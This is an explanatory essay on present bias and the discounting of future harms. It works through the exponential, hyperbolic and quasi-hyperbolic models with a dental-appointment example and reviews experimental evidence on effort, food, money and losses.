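# Present bias and the discounting of future harms, and whether advisory AI should correct for them

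## What is present bias, and how does it differ from caring less about the future?

Present bias is the extra weight that people give to what happens now over everything that happens later. Economists and psychologists use the idea to explain why people who want to save, diet, quit smoking or see a dentist keep putting it off. It is a form of discounting, which means giving an outcome less weight because it is further off. Nearly everyone discounts to some degree, often for ordinary reasons, because the later outcome may never arrive or money in hand may earn interest. Present bias is a narrower and odder pattern, in which a person's choice can reverse as the moment approaches. Someone can sincerely judge that a dental treatment is worth having, book it a month ahead, and cancel on the morning of the appointment although nothing about the tooth has changed.

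Advisory systems are software that recommends, ranks or answers in order to help a person decide, such as chat assistants and video recommenders. They can draw on stated preferences, which are what people say they want or ask for, and on revealed preferences, which are what an observer infers that people want from what they do. Someone who says "I want this tooth fixed" but misses the dentist appointment has a stated preference that conflicts with the revealed one, which creates a practical difficulty for any system advising them.

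### Three formulas for the weight of a later outcome

All the models here use the same device. They multiply a later outcome by a number, the discount factor, to get its weight in a decision now. They differ in how that number shrinks as the delay D grows:

- Exponential discounting: δ^D
- Hyperbolic discounting: 1/(1 + kD)
- The quasi-hyperbolic or "β, δ" model: 1 if the outcome is immediate (D = 0), and β × δ^D if it comes at any later time

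The symbols δ (delta) and β (beta) stand for numbers between 0 and 1, and a larger k means steeper discounting.

Under the exponential formula, an outcome loses the same fraction of its remaining weight in every period. With δ = 0.9 per year, the weight is 0.9 after one year, 0.81 after two and 0.43 after eight. Under the hyperbolic formula, the fraction lost is large at first and then shrinks. With k = 0.1 per day, the first day of delay takes off about 9 percent and the thirty-first only about 2.4 percent. The β, δ model puts all the extra steepness into a single drop between "now" and "not now". Collins, in *Present bias*, plots it with β = 0.75 and δ = 0.9. The weight falls by almost a third in the first period, to 0.675, and then by a tenth in each later period, reaching about 0.61 after two periods and 0.32 after eight.

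Only the exponential formula keeps plans stable. Suppose one outcome arrives after D days and another d days after that. A choice between them depends on the ratio of their weights. Under exponential discounting, this ratio is δ^D / δ^(D+d), or 1/δ^d, which does not depend on D, so the order of the two outcomes is the same from a year away as from an hour away. Under the hyperbolic formula, the ratio is (1 + k(D+d)) / (1 + kD), which is large when D is small and shrinks towards 1 as D grows. Under β, δ, it is 1/(β × δ^d) if the earlier outcome is immediate and 1/δ^d if it is not. In both of these cases, the passage of time alone can change the choice. *Time Discounting and Time Preference* (Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue, 2002), a review of the field, recounts that the economist Robert Strotz recognised in the 1950s that the same holds for every discount function except the exponential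 one. The review adds that exponential discounting guarantees stable plans only if the person applies the same δ on every date. Someone who discounts at one constant rate this year and another next year can also go back on a plan.

### The dental appointment, in numbers

Suppose a treatment causes 10 units of discomfort on the day and prevents 12 units of pain some months later. The patient has β = 0.75 and δ = 1. (The 0.75 keeps the arithmetic easy; measured values vary with the task.) Because δ is 1, pain in one year and pain in ten years count equally for this patient, each at three quarters of the weight of pain now.

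A month ahead, both the treatment and the later pain lie in the future, so β shrinks both. The patient compares 7.5 with 9 and books. On the day, the discomfort is immediate and counts in full, while the pain it would prevent is still in the future. The patient now compares 10 with 9 and postpones. The booking matches the patient's long-run judgement, which is what a person would choose when none of the outcomes is immediate. O'Donoghue and Rabin (2015), in *Present Bias*, use a close counterpart, "long-run utility", which they calculate by setting β to 1. The patient would then compare 10 with 12 and choose the treatment, as they did a month ahead.

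The switch from booking to cancelling is a preference reversal, which is a change of choice between the same two dated outcomes as the earlier one approaches. A patient who cancels because a new X-ray shows a healthy tooth has not reversed in this sense, because the X-ray changed what the patient knows about the appointment's value. *"Eyes open" self-control*, by the psychiatrist George Ainslie, gives the usual definition of impulsiveness as a temporary preference for an option that is poorer by the person's own usual standards, with no new information about its value.

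The hyperbolic formula also produces reversals, though their timing differs. Suppose k = 0.1 per day and a person can have 60 units of relief now or 100 units in ten days. The later relief has a weight of 1/(1 + 1), so it is worth 50 now, and the person chooses the 60. If both options are delayed by 30 days, their values become 60/4 = 15 and 100/5 = 20, and the person prefers the larger one. The preference switches when the earlier relief is five days away and both are worth 40. An exponential discounter who also values 100 units in ten days at 50 would choose the smaller relief both times, because the values would be 60 and 50 without the delay and 7.5 and 6.25 with it.

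So the hyperbolic chooser switches preference five days early, while the patient in the β, δ model switches only when the discomfort is immediate. If the second model is right, a patient asked on the evening before the appointment will still give the long-run answer. O'Donoghue and Rabin think this model is closer to the psychology, and that the pull is overwhelmingly towards "now", but they concede that little direct evidence compares the two forms. The formula doesn't specify how long "now" lasts.

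Experiments on preference reversals commonly ask people to make two choices in one sitting. Someone may prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, yet prefer $100 now to $110 tomorrow. As Frederick and colleagues point out, this shows two preferences that the person holds at the same moment. To conclude that the person would switch to the $100 once the 30 days had passed, researchers must also assume that people discount from each new date in the same way.

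### Other reasons for choosing sooner

Steady impatience can also lead a patient to miss treatment. Imagine a second patient with no present bias (β = 1) but a δ of 0.75 per year, and suppose the pain comes one year after the treatment. On the day, this patient also compares 10 with 9 and stays at home. A month ahead, the figures are about 9.8 and 8.8, so this patient would not have booked. An observer who sees only who turns up for treatment cannot tell the two patients apart, but only the first booked and then went against their own judgement.

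Present bias also does not imply little concern for the distant future. In one comparison from Collins, a present-biased person has β = 0.75 and δ = 0.9, and an unbiased person has δ = 0.75. The present-biased person gives less weight to an outcome one period away (0.675 against 0.75) but more to an outcome eight periods away (0.32 against 0.10). So a present-biased person who puts off going to the dentist may well take more care over their old age than the unbiased person does.

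Steady impatience is a poor explanation of any haste that shows up over days. O'Donoghue and Rabin imagine a man who cares 1 percent more about his wellbeing today than tomorrow. If he discounted exponentially, his weight on wellbeing a year away would be 0.99^365, or 0.026, so he would care about 40 times more about now than about the same date next year, which nobody does. A gap of 0.1 percent a day seems more plausible because it compounds to a weight of 0.69 after a year, but exponential discounting then requires the same 0.69 between the seventh year from now and the eighth. They conclude that almost any noticeable short-run impatience is evidence of present bias. The arithmetic is hard to fault, but it applies to wellbeing itself, after every other reason for preferring "sooner" has been excluded.

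Frederick and colleagues use "time discounting" for caring less about a later consequence for any reason, and "time preference" for preferring earlier wellbeing to later wellbeing as such. Time preference is close to what philosophers call pure time preference, which means giving less weight to wellbeing only because it comes later, and not because of risk, interest or growing wealth. A δ below 1 can represent pure time preference, provided that δ does not also reflect those other reasons. Whether pure time preference is irrational is a separate dispute.

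Risk is probably the easiest motive to mistake for present bias. An unbiased patient who thinks there is one chance in four that the tooth will never hurt expects 9 units of pain rather than 12, and so has no reason to accept a burden of 10 on any date to avoid it. People may also prefer immediate rewards partly because those rewards are certain. In an experiment by Keren and Roelofsma, described by Frederick and colleagues, 82 percent of people offered either 100 Dutch florins at once or 110 in a month took the immediate sum. When a second group chose between a 50 percent chance of each, only 39 percent took the immediate option.

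Money brings further complications. A person may sensibly prefer $100 now to $200 in ten years if they expect to invest it and have more than $200 by then. Inflation, or the prospect of being richer later, also makes a future $100 worth less to its owner. Someone who cannot borrow and has rent to pay needs the cash now. These reasons don't explain why someone with several thousand dollars in an account at 4 percent would still rather have $100 today than $150 in a year. Frederick and colleagues suspect that such people simply ignore the capital market when they answer. Still, O'Donoghue and Rabin's first lesson is that present bias concerns the timing of wellbeing, not the timing of payments. People who can save and borrow freely should take whichever payment makes them wealthier and then spend when they like, however present-biased they are. Discomfort in a dentist's chair is a cleaner case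 because people can't use saving or borrowing to change when they feel it.

### Naive and sophisticated patients

A present-biased person's behavior depends on whether they foresee the bias. A naive person doesn't foresee it and expects to follow their current plan, while a sophisticated person correctly predicts their later choices.

On the day of the appointment, the naive patient sees three options. Going today is worth −10 + 9, or −1. Going next month seems worth 0.75 × (12 − 10), or +1.5. Never going is worth 0. The patient rebooks, intending to go, but a month later the figures are the same, so the patient rebooks again without ever deciding to forgo treatment. Shefrin (2025) describes this pattern as putting off until tomorrow what one could do today, then putting it off again when tomorrow arrives.

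The sophisticated patient knows they will refuse again next month, so the +1.5 is not available. The choice is between −1 for going now and 0 for staying at home, so this patient stays at home too.

Self-knowledge helps when delay makes the treatment less effective. Suppose the treatment prevents 14 units of pain if it happens today, 13 if it happens next month, and one unit less for each further month. Going today is now worth −10 + 10.5, or +0.5. The naive patient compares that with +2.25 for going next month, and waits. Next month, going is worth −0.25 and waiting again looks better, so the patient keeps waiting until the treatment is no longer worth having. The sophisticated patient realizes that they will refuse next month and every month after that, so they go today. But a slightly overconfident patient, who expects a β of 0.8 next month when it will really be 0.75, predicts that they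 will go then, waits, and never gets treated. The example fits a general result of O'Donoghue and Rabin that Frederick and colleagues report. Fully sophisticated people cannot procrastinate severely, but people who are only a little naive can.

Sophisticated people also have a reason to use a commitment device, which is a restriction or penalty that a person accepts in advance to bind their later choices. In the original example, attending the appointment falls 1 unit short of seeming worthwhile on the day, so a charge for missing it would change the patient's decision if it weighs more than 1 unit. If the lost money would have paid for later pleasures, β shrinks the charge as well, and it must be worth more than about 1.33 units. A month ahead, a sophisticated patient should gladly accept the charge, since it secures the treatment and they never expect to pay. Commitment devices need not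 involve money. *Basic Behavioral Processes Involved in Procrastination* gives the example of a student who goes to the library to start a term paper, out of reach of friends and television. A naive patient sees no use for a commitment device. A nudge is less demanding, because it alters choices by changing how options appear, without removing any or changing their cost much. For example, a receptionist might book the next visit unless the patient objects.

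Most people probably fall somewhere between naive and sophisticated, and it is hard to tell from their behaviour which they are closer to. O'Donoghue and Rabin mention shoppers who keep buying snacks in small, expensive packets. They may be doing this to ration themselves, or because they believe each time that they will not want many.

### Where the models came from

*Decision over Time as a By-Product of a Measure of Utility* (Fievet, 2021) shows that Paul Samuelson introduced the exponential formula in a 1937 article while trying to measure utility. He imagined a person spreading an income over time, and worked back from the pattern of spending to the person's utility function. Samuelson saw that with a constant discount rate the person would make the same decisions later as at the outset. But he called it "completely arbitrary" to assume that people maximise a discounted sum of utility,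 and he disavowed any connection between utility in his sense and welfare. Economists adopted the model anyway, both as a description of behaviour and as a standard for public policy. Frederick and colleagues attribute this largely to its simplicity and its resemblance to compound interest.

In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1955), Strotz studied people who do not follow their own plans. He described two strategies for those who foresee that they will change their minds. They can commit in advance, as Odysseus does in the paper's epigraph when he asks his crew to bind him and to tighten the ropes if he begs for release, or they can make only plans that they will later carry out. Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak wrote down the β, δ form in 1968 to study how much one generation cares about the next, and Jon Elster applied it to individual decisions in 1979.

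Psychologists reached similar findings by studying animals. *Avian Emotions* reviews work in which pigeons could earn a large reward by not pecking a key, but kept pecking for a small immediate one and lost a substantial amount of food. Ainslie studied the subject in pigeons from the 1970s, and in 1981 he and Richard Herrnstein reported that the birds' preferences reversed as the rewards drew near, a change that economic reasoning is unlikely to explain.

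Economists were slower to study the struggle for self-control. Shefrin and Thaler (1978), in *An Economic Theory of Self-Control*, complained that their colleagues had discussed inconsistency and commitment without dealing directly with self-control. David Laibson's 1994 dissertation was the turning point, reviving the β, δ form. He later argued that people may put their wealth into houses and other assets that are hard to sell partly to stop themselves from spending it. From 1999, Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin worked out what happens when people don't foresee their own self-control problems. One of their results concerns a woman who could straighten her garage shelves in half an hour but never does, because she is always about to spend a whole day clearing out the garage. If straightening the shelves had been her only option, she might have done it promptly.

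## How strong is present bias, and is it a preference or a miscalculation?

The dental patient who cancelled on the day had a β of 0.75. With any β above 0.83, the patient would have gone, because the 12 units of later pain would have outweighed the 10 units of discomfort even after discounting. So present bias explains the missed appointment only if it is strong enough. Economists have tried dozens of times to measure its strength.

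Cheung, Tymula and Wang (2025), in *A meta-analysis of quasi-hyperbolic discounting*, pooled 86 studies. They estimated β at 0.938 for money (95 percent confidence interval 0.905 to 0.972) and 0.750 for non-monetary rewards (0.643 to 0.857). For real effort, meaning tedious tasks that subjects actually have to do, the bias is stronger than for money but weaker than for other rewards such as real consumption. The average bias for non-monetary rewards would keep the dental patient at home (12 × 0.750 = 9), but the average bias for money would not (12 × 0.938 ≈ 11.3).

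The figure for money includes a correction for selective reporting. Researchers may be more likely to report a result that shows present bias than one that doesn't, which would pull the average reported estimate below the true value. Cheung and his co-authors found no sign of selective reporting for non-monetary rewards.

The 2021 working paper *Quasi-Hyperbolic Present Bias* (Cheung, Tymula and Wang) used 81 estimates from 62 papers and found an average of 0.82 for money before correction and 0.87 after it. The corrected penalty on later money has since halved, from 13 percent to about 6. The non-monetary figure also rose, from 0.66 to 0.75, though the earlier number rested on only 13 estimates. Even in the 2021 data, the estimates for money seemed to drift towards 1 over time.

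In the 2021 data, the mean estimate for money was 0.86 but the median was 0.96, because a minority of studies reported a very strong bias. About 57 percent of the estimates showed a significant present bias, 36 percent showed none, and 7 percent showed extra weight on the future. The bias was stronger among adults in general than among university students, and stronger among Europeans than North Americans. It was also stronger when researchers paid by bank transfer than when they paid in cash. There was no significant difference between real and hypothetical choices.

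*Meta-Analysis of Present-Bias Estimation Using Convex Time Budgets* (Imai, Rutter and Camerer, 2019) reached a compatible result from a narrower set of studies. It collected 220 estimates from 28 articles that used a single method, in which people divide a budget between two dates at various interest rates. On average, the estimates showed present bias, along with modest selective reporting. The type of reward explained more of the variation than anything else, though less so after correcting for selective reporting. In the studies of money, the estimates also depended on how long subjects waited for the supposedly immediate payment. The paper mentions an experiment by Ned Augenblick in which a delay of a few hours reduced present bias substantially. If that is typical, people treat only a short period as "now", and a study that pays its "immediate" money a few hours later may miss much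 of their present bias.

### Why money is a poor test

Because people can save and borrow, the date they receive money is a poor guide to when they will spend it. Someone who can save at 4 percent and borrow at 8 should choose $110 in a year over $100 now, however impatient they are, and borrow if they want to spend today. If the later sum is $103, they should take the $100 and save whatever they don't need now. The choice depends on when they want to spend only if the later sum is between $104 and $108. More generally, *Working Over Time* (Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger, 2013) argues that choices over money should reveal only the range between a person's saving and borrowing rates.

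Trust is another difficulty, because a subject who doubts that the experimenter will pay next month has a good reason to take the money today. In 1981, Richard Thaler wondered whether subjects would believe a promise of payment in five years. A later payment can also be more trouble to collect. Augenblick and his co-authors cite several experiments that controlled closely for both problems, and in these, present bias over money almost disappeared in the aggregate.

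However, the argument about borrowing is stronger in theory than in practice. When Maribeth Coller and Melonie Williams fully explained it to their subjects and told them the market interest rates, the answers changed only slightly. Most people, it seems, do not treat a laboratory question as a financial problem. Measures of present bias based on choices about money also predict some behaviour outside the laboratory. Augenblick and colleagues acknowledge this but do not settle on a reason.

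### Seven weeks of dull work

To avoid these problems, Augenblick, Muriel Niederle and Charles Sprenger asked people when they wanted to work. They recruited 102 people from a subject pool at the University of California, Berkeley, for a seven-week study. Everyone who finished received $100 in the last week, and anyone who did not received $10, so the timing of the work did not affect the pay. The two jobs were copying lines of blurred, meaningless Greek text by clicking on letters and completing four rows of a Tetris game. Each task took just under a minute at first.

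In week 1, the subjects used sliders to divide tasks between week 2 and week 3. They did this at five exchange rates for each of the two jobs, with each task done in week 2 replacing between half a task and one and a half tasks in week 3. In week 2, with the work due that day, they made the same ten choices again without seeing their earlier answers. A computer then picked one of the 20 choices at random, with a 90 percent chance of picking one from week 2, and the subject had to do the work it specified.

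Every week the subjects also had to do ten tasks of each job before anything else, so they couldn't avoid the bother of logging in by moving all their work to another week, and they had a fresh memory of how tedious the tasks were each time they chose.

The main analysis covers 80 people. When asked a week ahead, they allocated an average of 26.59 tasks to week 2, but when asked on the day they allocated 24.12, about 9 percent fewer. This corresponds to a β of 0.888. The same people also divided sums of money between dates three or six weeks apart, with any immediate share paid in cash on the spot. For money, β was 0.974 overall and 0.988 for the three-week gaps alone, the latter statistically indistinguishable from 1. The difference in β between effort and money was statistically significant.

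This is good evidence that people treat work due today differently from work due next week, but the amounts are small. The average cut of two and a half tasks comes to about two minutes of work. The researchers repeated the exercise in weeks 4 to 6, and across both rounds the cut was closer to 6 percent than 9.

The design may understate the bias. People who will do seven weeks of chores for $100 at the end are probably more patient than most. The pull of the present may also have been weakened because any one choice made on the day had only a 9 percent chance of counting, so a subject who used the slider to put off work was not certain to escape any. Reddinger (2025) tested this by having workers divide 30 to 50 minutes of tasks between two weeks, first two days ahead and then with the work imminent. He found far greater present bias when the immediate consequence was certain. If that result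 replicates, many of the published estimates for effort are too close to 1.

A change of plan may also come from a bad forecast. Somebody who expects to be free next Tuesday evening, but turns out to be busy, will cut back on planned work even without present bias. In another experiment with real effort, Gibson, an economist at Williams College, studied how people respond to information about their own past choices. The results ruled out present bias as the only source of inconsistency and were consistent with people being too optimistic about the future. Optimism is unlikely to fully explain the Berkeley results, though, because the subjects who cut back also tended to be those who later chose an arrangement that favoured their first answers.

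### Fruit next week, chocolate today

Reversals are much larger with food. *Predicting Hunger* (Read and van Leeuwen, 1998) describes an experiment on 200 employees of banks, insurance companies, shops, a hospital and the university in Amsterdam. The researchers told the employees they would return in a week with free snacks, and each person chose in advance from apples, bananas, crisps, coated nuts, Mars bars and Snickers bars. The researchers returned at the promised time and let everyone choose again, without mentioning the earlier choice.

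They also varied hunger by approaching people either right after lunch or late in the afternoon. They visited each person twice, so there were four groups of 50.

| When choosing ahead | On the day | Chose fruit ahead | Of these, switched to an unhealthy snack | Of the rest, switched to fruit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry | Hungry | 22% | 82% | 5% |
| Full | Hungry | 44% | 82% | 7% |
| Hungry | Full | 56% | 69% | 0% |
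| Full | Full | 74% | 62% | 8% |

Across the four groups, about 70 of the 99 people who had planned to eat fruit chose something else, while only about five of the other 101 switched to fruit.

Hunger explains part of this. People who were hungry when they chose ahead picked more unhealthy snacks than people who had just eaten, even when both groups were choosing for the same time of day. Their current hunger partly shaped what they chose for later. Someone who plans when full and eats when hungry could therefore change their mind without any present bias. But a change in hunger cannot explain the results in the first and last groups, whose hunger was the same on both visits. In the group that had just had lunch both times, 37 of the 50 people planned to have fruit and about 15 took it.

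Many people felt that they ought to stick with their first choice, and the researchers reminded them that they could have anything they liked. This may have encouraged switching, but it wouldn't explain why almost all the switches were to chocolate, crisps and nuts.

More importantly, the experiment doesn't give a value for β. If someone choosing in advance only slightly prefers an apple to a Snickers bar, a slight present bias will reverse that preference. Frequent reversals can therefore result from a strong bias or from many close decisions, and the snack study can't distinguish between the two.

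### Fifty dollars, shrunk twelve times

Most of the evidence on money is less direct than watching people change their plans. Researchers ask people what sum today would be worth as much to them as, say, $50 in a week, a year or seven years, then fit a curve to the answers. The typical curve is hyperbolic, and its early drop produces a β below 1 when researchers fit the β, δ model to it.

Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2025), in *Complexity and Time*, argue that this shape is largely a product of bad arithmetic. To test this, they compared questions about delay with "atemporal mirrors", which involve no delay. Instead of valuing $50 in 12 months, subjects valued "$50 shrunk 12 times", with each step taking off 4 percent, and the researchers paid any winnings at once. The right answer is 50 × 0.96^12, or about $30.60, regardless of a subject's tastes, and anyone who gives a different value loses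 money on average. In the main experiment, 500 people answered 18 questions of each kind, some starting with the mirrors and others with the delays.

The mirrors produced the same curve. People undervalued sums that shrank only a few times and overvalued sums that shrank many times. In the questions about delay, the annual discount rate implied by people's answers fell by 5.6 percentage points for each extra year. In the mirrors it fell 86 percent as much, by 4.8 points for every 12 extra steps.

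It isn't obvious why poor arithmetic should take this particular form. Enke and Graeber (2022), in *Noisy Cognition and Intertemporal Choice*, offer a simple model. Someone who finds a valuation hard will settle on a mixture of the right answer and a middling default. Suppose the default is half of the stated sum and the mixture is half and half. For $100, the results would be as follows:

| Times shrunk by 4% | Right answer | Answer given | Implied shrinkage per step |
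|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $96.00 | $73.00 | 27% |
| 12 | $61.30 | $55.60 | 4.8% |
| 84 | $3.20 | $26.60 | 1.6% |

This person looks extremely impatient over one step and very patient over 84, but their only error is that their answers change too little with the number of steps.

Enke and colleagues fitted the β, δ model to participants' actual answers about shrinking sums and got the correct δ of 0.96 and a β of 0.85. That β would usually count as strong evidence of present bias, but the task involved no delay. It is also further from 1 than the meta-analysis estimate of 0.938 for money, although the methods differ too much for a direct comparison.

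They then checked whether the same people made the same mistakes in both tasks. The correlation between a person's answers about shrinking and their answers about delay was 0.34, after allowing for differences between the questions. This is in the same range as the correlation between people's answers to identical questions about delay asked several months apart. The correlation could also arise if some people choose near the middle of any list, but that explanation would do little to support the idea that the answers express a preference about time.

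A second line of evidence comes from 645 further subjects, who stated after each choice how certain they were that they valued the later sum at the amount they had indicated. The researchers call any shortfall from 100 percent "cognitive uncertainty". Subjects expressed some doubt in three quarters of their decisions, and when a question was repeated, they gave a different answer 60 percent of the time. As the delay increased from about a month to seven years, the implied annual discount rate fell by a factor of 4.5 in the doubtful decisions and by a factor of 2 in the confident ones. Where subjects were both confident and consistent, the fall was a tenth as large as in the rest.

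People who are sure of their choices discount almost exponentially. A β fitted to the confident decisions alone is 0.87, compared with 0.72 for the doubtful ones and 1 for exponential discounting. Some of the gap between 0.87 and 1 may be an artefact of pooling people with different discount rates, which makes the average curve non-exponential even if each person's curve is exponential.

The researchers also made the choices harder to evaluate by writing either the amounts or the dates as arithmetic problems, such as "(4\*8/2)+(8\*9/2)-12" dollars for $40, and giving participants 25 seconds to answer. Average uncertainty rose from about 22 to 35 percent, and the discount curve became more hyperbolic.

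Most of these questions were hypothetical, so the researchers could ask about delays of up to seven years. They repeated the study with real food delivery vouchers, each valid for only one week, and found the same link between doubt and the shape of the curve over delays of up to a year.

All this undermines estimates of β that rest on the shape of a discounting curve, but not tests that use a front-end delay. In these tests, the researcher moves both payments into the future by the same amount, so that a choice between today and six months from now becomes a choice between six and twelve months from now. The gap between the payments stays the same, so a person who responds too little to its length will make the same mistake both times. In the questions about delay, delaying both payments lowered the implied annual discount rate by about 4 percentage points, as present bias predicts, while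 in the mirrors it raised the rate. The size of the effect was unrelated to how unsure people were. Enke and his co-authors accept this as a sign of true present bias, though in their data the bias is much smaller than the fitted curves suggest.

The Berkeley subjects always divided work between the same two dates, a week apart, and the Amsterdam office workers choosing snacks did not have to weigh one delay against another. Errors in combining sums and delays are therefore unlikely to explain either result. Enke and his co-authors do suggest that their findings might extend to choices about consumption, which are no easier to think through, but they leave testing this to future experiments.

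### Doubtful rewards and blurred ones

Two other accounts explain hyperbolic curves without assuming a preference for the present. The first is that a later reward may never come. Peter Sozou showed in 1998 that a person who faces a constant daily chance of losing the reward, but doesn't know how large the chance is, can discount hyperbolically, because the longer the reward survives, the lower the person estimates the risk to be. If the person's beliefs about the daily risk follow an exponential distribution with mean k, the probability of still having the reward after D days averages 1/(1 + kD), which is the hyperbolic formula.

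But such a person will not go back on a plan. In the earlier choice between 60 units of relief in 30 days and 100 units in 40, with k at 0.1 per day, the later option is worth more today, by 20 to 15. If both are still on offer after 30 days, the person learns that the risk is lower than they feared, and their estimate of it falls to 0.025 per day. The later 100 units are now worth 80, so they still prefer it to the 60. Unknown risk can therefore explain why people give seemingly inconsistent answers to two questions in one sitting, but not why someone who chose an apple last week takes a Mars bar today.

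People may also value certainty for its own sake, as the choices over Dutch florins suggested. In an experiment by James Andreoni and Charles Sprenger, which Augenblick and colleagues describe, subjects preferred an early payment that was sure to arrive over a later one that had an 80 percent chance of arriving. When the chances were 50 percent for the early payment and 40 percent for the later one, they became more patient, although the later payment was still four fifths as likely as the earlier. In choices about money, a preference for certainty can look exactly like present bias. Reddinger's result on effort suggests that the two also reinforce each other.

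Xavier Gabaix and David Laibson model people whose impressions of future costs and benefits are noisy. A sensible person who knows this will shift their estimates toward what such outcomes are usually like. If the usual value is zero and the variance of the noise grows in proportion to the delay D, the weight on the impression is again 1/(1 + kD), where k is now the noise added per day relative to the real variation between outcomes. A dental patient who reasons this way cares about next year's toothache as much as today's but has only a vague idea of what it will be like.

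The model is an appealing explanation of how people discount harms they have never experienced. It explains choices about money less well, because the mirror tasks produce much the same discounting curve even though they involve no future to picture. Enke and colleagues conclude that the curve comes from a more general difficulty in combining several pieces of information into one value.

If present bias is an error of any kind, people who suspect that they have chosen badly should welcome help, whereas someone who simply likes money early would have no reason to listen. Enke and Graeber let participants revise a decision in line with the advice of professional economists, and those who had been unsure were twice as likely to do so.

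Uncertainty is associated with the arithmetic errors that make people look impatient over short delays and patient over long ones. But in the same study it was unrelated to front-end delay effects, which reflect the extra pull of "now". A person reaching for the chocolate bar may be quite sure that they want it. The people most open to correction are therefore not necessarily the most present-biased, and their deference is not evidence of whether the economists were right.

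### How much is left, and in whom

Little present bias remains for money. The average of 0.938 is close to 1, and it probably still contains some of the errors that the mirrors exposed, because many of the underlying studies infer β from lists of choices over different delays. The evidence is stronger for work and food, where the bias appears when the same people face the same choice at two distances in time. Those estimates run from about 0.89 for the Berkeley chores to 0.75 for non-monetary rewards as a whole. A bias of that size can change close decisions, but it is too small to explain why someone would ruin their health for one evening's pleasure.

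Averages like these describe few individuals. In the Berkeley study, only about a quarter of the subjects had a β near 1 for effort. About 56 percent were present-biased, and 29 percent had the opposite bias, taking on more of the work when the day came. For money, nearly 60 percent had a β near 1.

People's β for effort was essentially uncorrelated with their β for money (−0.05). When the researchers used data from both rounds and classified people only as biased or unbiased, the correlation was 0.24, so the two may share a common trait. But a test with money is a weak guide to who will put off a chore. Some of the variation between people is also measurement error, since each person's β for effort comes from just 20 choices about Greek letter and Tetris tasks.

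## Do people discount future harms as steeply as future gains?

People discount future harms much less than future gains on average, a finding known as the sign effect. The dental patient was weighing two harms, discomfort now and pain later, but tests of discounting nearly always offer people money. Mansell, Li and Hardisty (2024), in *Assessing patience and predictivity validity for mixed sign intertemporal choices*, reviewed 100 papers that compared such tests with behaviour outside the laboratory, and 93 percent of the studies used only gains.

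### The same $500, received and paid

Suppose someone can receive either $500 now or $550 in a year, and separately must pay either $500 now or $550 in a year. If they take the $500 now, their discount factor for a year is below 0.91, because they value the later $550 at less than $500. The same factor should lead them to delay the payment, since losing $550 next year would also feel smaller than losing $500 today. Many people instead prefer to receive the $500 now and pay the $500 now.

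Paying at once is sensible for anyone who can borrow at less than 10 percent, because it saves money. The same person should wait for the $550 rather than take less money now.

Researchers put these choices to 13,629 people in 61 countries. They set the smaller sum at about a tenth of average monthly household income, or $500 in the United States. People who took the $500 were then offered $600 later, and $750 if they still refused to wait. People who chose to wait were offered $510 and then $505. The researchers repeated the questions with payments instead of gains and looked for five departures from standard discounting, including present bias. About 54 percent of people showed at least one. Discounting gains and losses differently was the most common, at 40.1 percent overall, and ranked first in 49 of the 61 countries.

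All the choices were hypothetical, and the researchers discarded nearly half of the original responses, many of them incomplete or too quick. The people who remained were probably younger and better educated than others in their countries, since recruitment was mostly online. Still, the asymmetry seems unlikely to be limited to particular countries, because differences between countries accounted for no more than 8 percent of the variation in any of the anomalies.

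Overall discounting was somewhat higher in countries with more unequal incomes, but a person's income relative to the national median made no significant difference. Inflation had a stronger effect. Where prices were rising very fast, people strongly preferred immediate gains, which is reasonable because at 50 percent inflation, $550 in a year buys only what $367 buys today. But inflation also makes a fixed payment cheaper to meet later, so it can't explain why people in these countries did not discount future payments as steeply as future gains.

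### Fines, dirty air and illness

Someone who pays $500 now to avoid paying $550 next year may discount losses a little, not discount them at all, or prefer to take the loss sooner. To tell these apart, David Hardisty and Elke Weber (2009) included choices in which the later loss was smaller. Their work forms part of Hardisty (2011), *Temporal Discounting of Losses*.

In the first study, 65 people considered a $250 lottery win, a $250 parking fine, and a temporary change in their surroundings, such as three weeks of cleaner or dirtier air. The second study analysed the answers of 118 people from the US zip codes with the worst air, and added 12 weeks of better or worse health. Participants chose between having each event now and having a larger or smaller version in a year. Hardisty and Weber found the point at which the two seemed equal and converted it into the k of the hyperbolic formula,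 measured here per year. If k is 0.35, for example, an outcome a year away has 1/1.35, or 0.74, of the weight it would have now.

| Outcome | k for gains | k for losses | Did not discount the loss, or wanted it sooner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money, first study | 0.35 | 0.06 | 28% |
| Air quality, first study | 0.45 | 0.08 | 35% |
| Better public transport, or rubbish in the streets | 0.49 | 0.09 | 35% |
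| Money, second study | 0.58 | 0.07 | 29% |
| Air quality, second study | 0.45 | 0.13 | 25% |
| Health, second study | 0.77 | −0.01 | 43% |

In the first study, participants valued winning $250 now as much as winning $337.50 in a year, but considered losing $250 now only as bad as losing $265 in a year. The gap was wider for health. Participants valued 12 weeks of better health now as much as 21.2 weeks of it a year later, but considered 12 weeks of illness now as bad as 11.9 weeks of it a year later.

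Discount rates depended far more on whether the outcome was good or bad than on whether it involved money, air quality or health. The studies found no significant difference between money and air quality, although the first study was too small to detect a modest difference. The exact figures are also somewhat uncertain, because people discounted everything more steeply when the questions about gains came first.

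The average discount rate for illness was near zero because it combined people who wanted opposite things, not because people were indifferent to when they fell ill. If 43 percent gave an illness next year the same weight as one now or wanted it sooner, the other 57 percent preferred to fall ill later.

How steeply people discounted money gains barely predicted how steeply they discounted money losses. Across three studies, the correlation between the two ranged from −0.20 to 0.08. In the second study, the correlation between discounting money losses and discounting illness was 0.39. A test that offers people cash is therefore a poor guide to how they weigh future harms, just as it was to who would put off a chore.

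### Suffering in advance

Loewenstein (1987), in *Anticipation and the Valuation of Delayed Consumption*, proposed that people start to suffer from a bad event before it happens. He asked 30 undergraduates for the most they would pay to avoid a 110-volt electric shock at various dates. On average, they would pay slightly more to avoid a shock in three days than an immediate one, and much more to avoid one in a year or ten years. They discounted losses of $4 and $1,000 in the usual way, so they would pay less to avoid a later loss than an earlier one.

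In Loewenstein's model, people weigh both a future pain and the dread they feel while waiting for it, which builds as the date approaches. A longer delay makes the pain itself count for less but adds to the dread.

The dental patient from earlier, with a β of 0.75, might have to choose between having the treatment today and having it in a month, with 10 units of discomfort either way. Without dread, the patient prefers to wait, because the later discomfort counts as only 7.5. If a month of waiting adds 4 units of dread, and β shrinks those as well, waiting counts as 0.75 × 14, or 10.5, and the patient goes today. With 3 units of dread, waiting counts as 9.75 and the patient waits.

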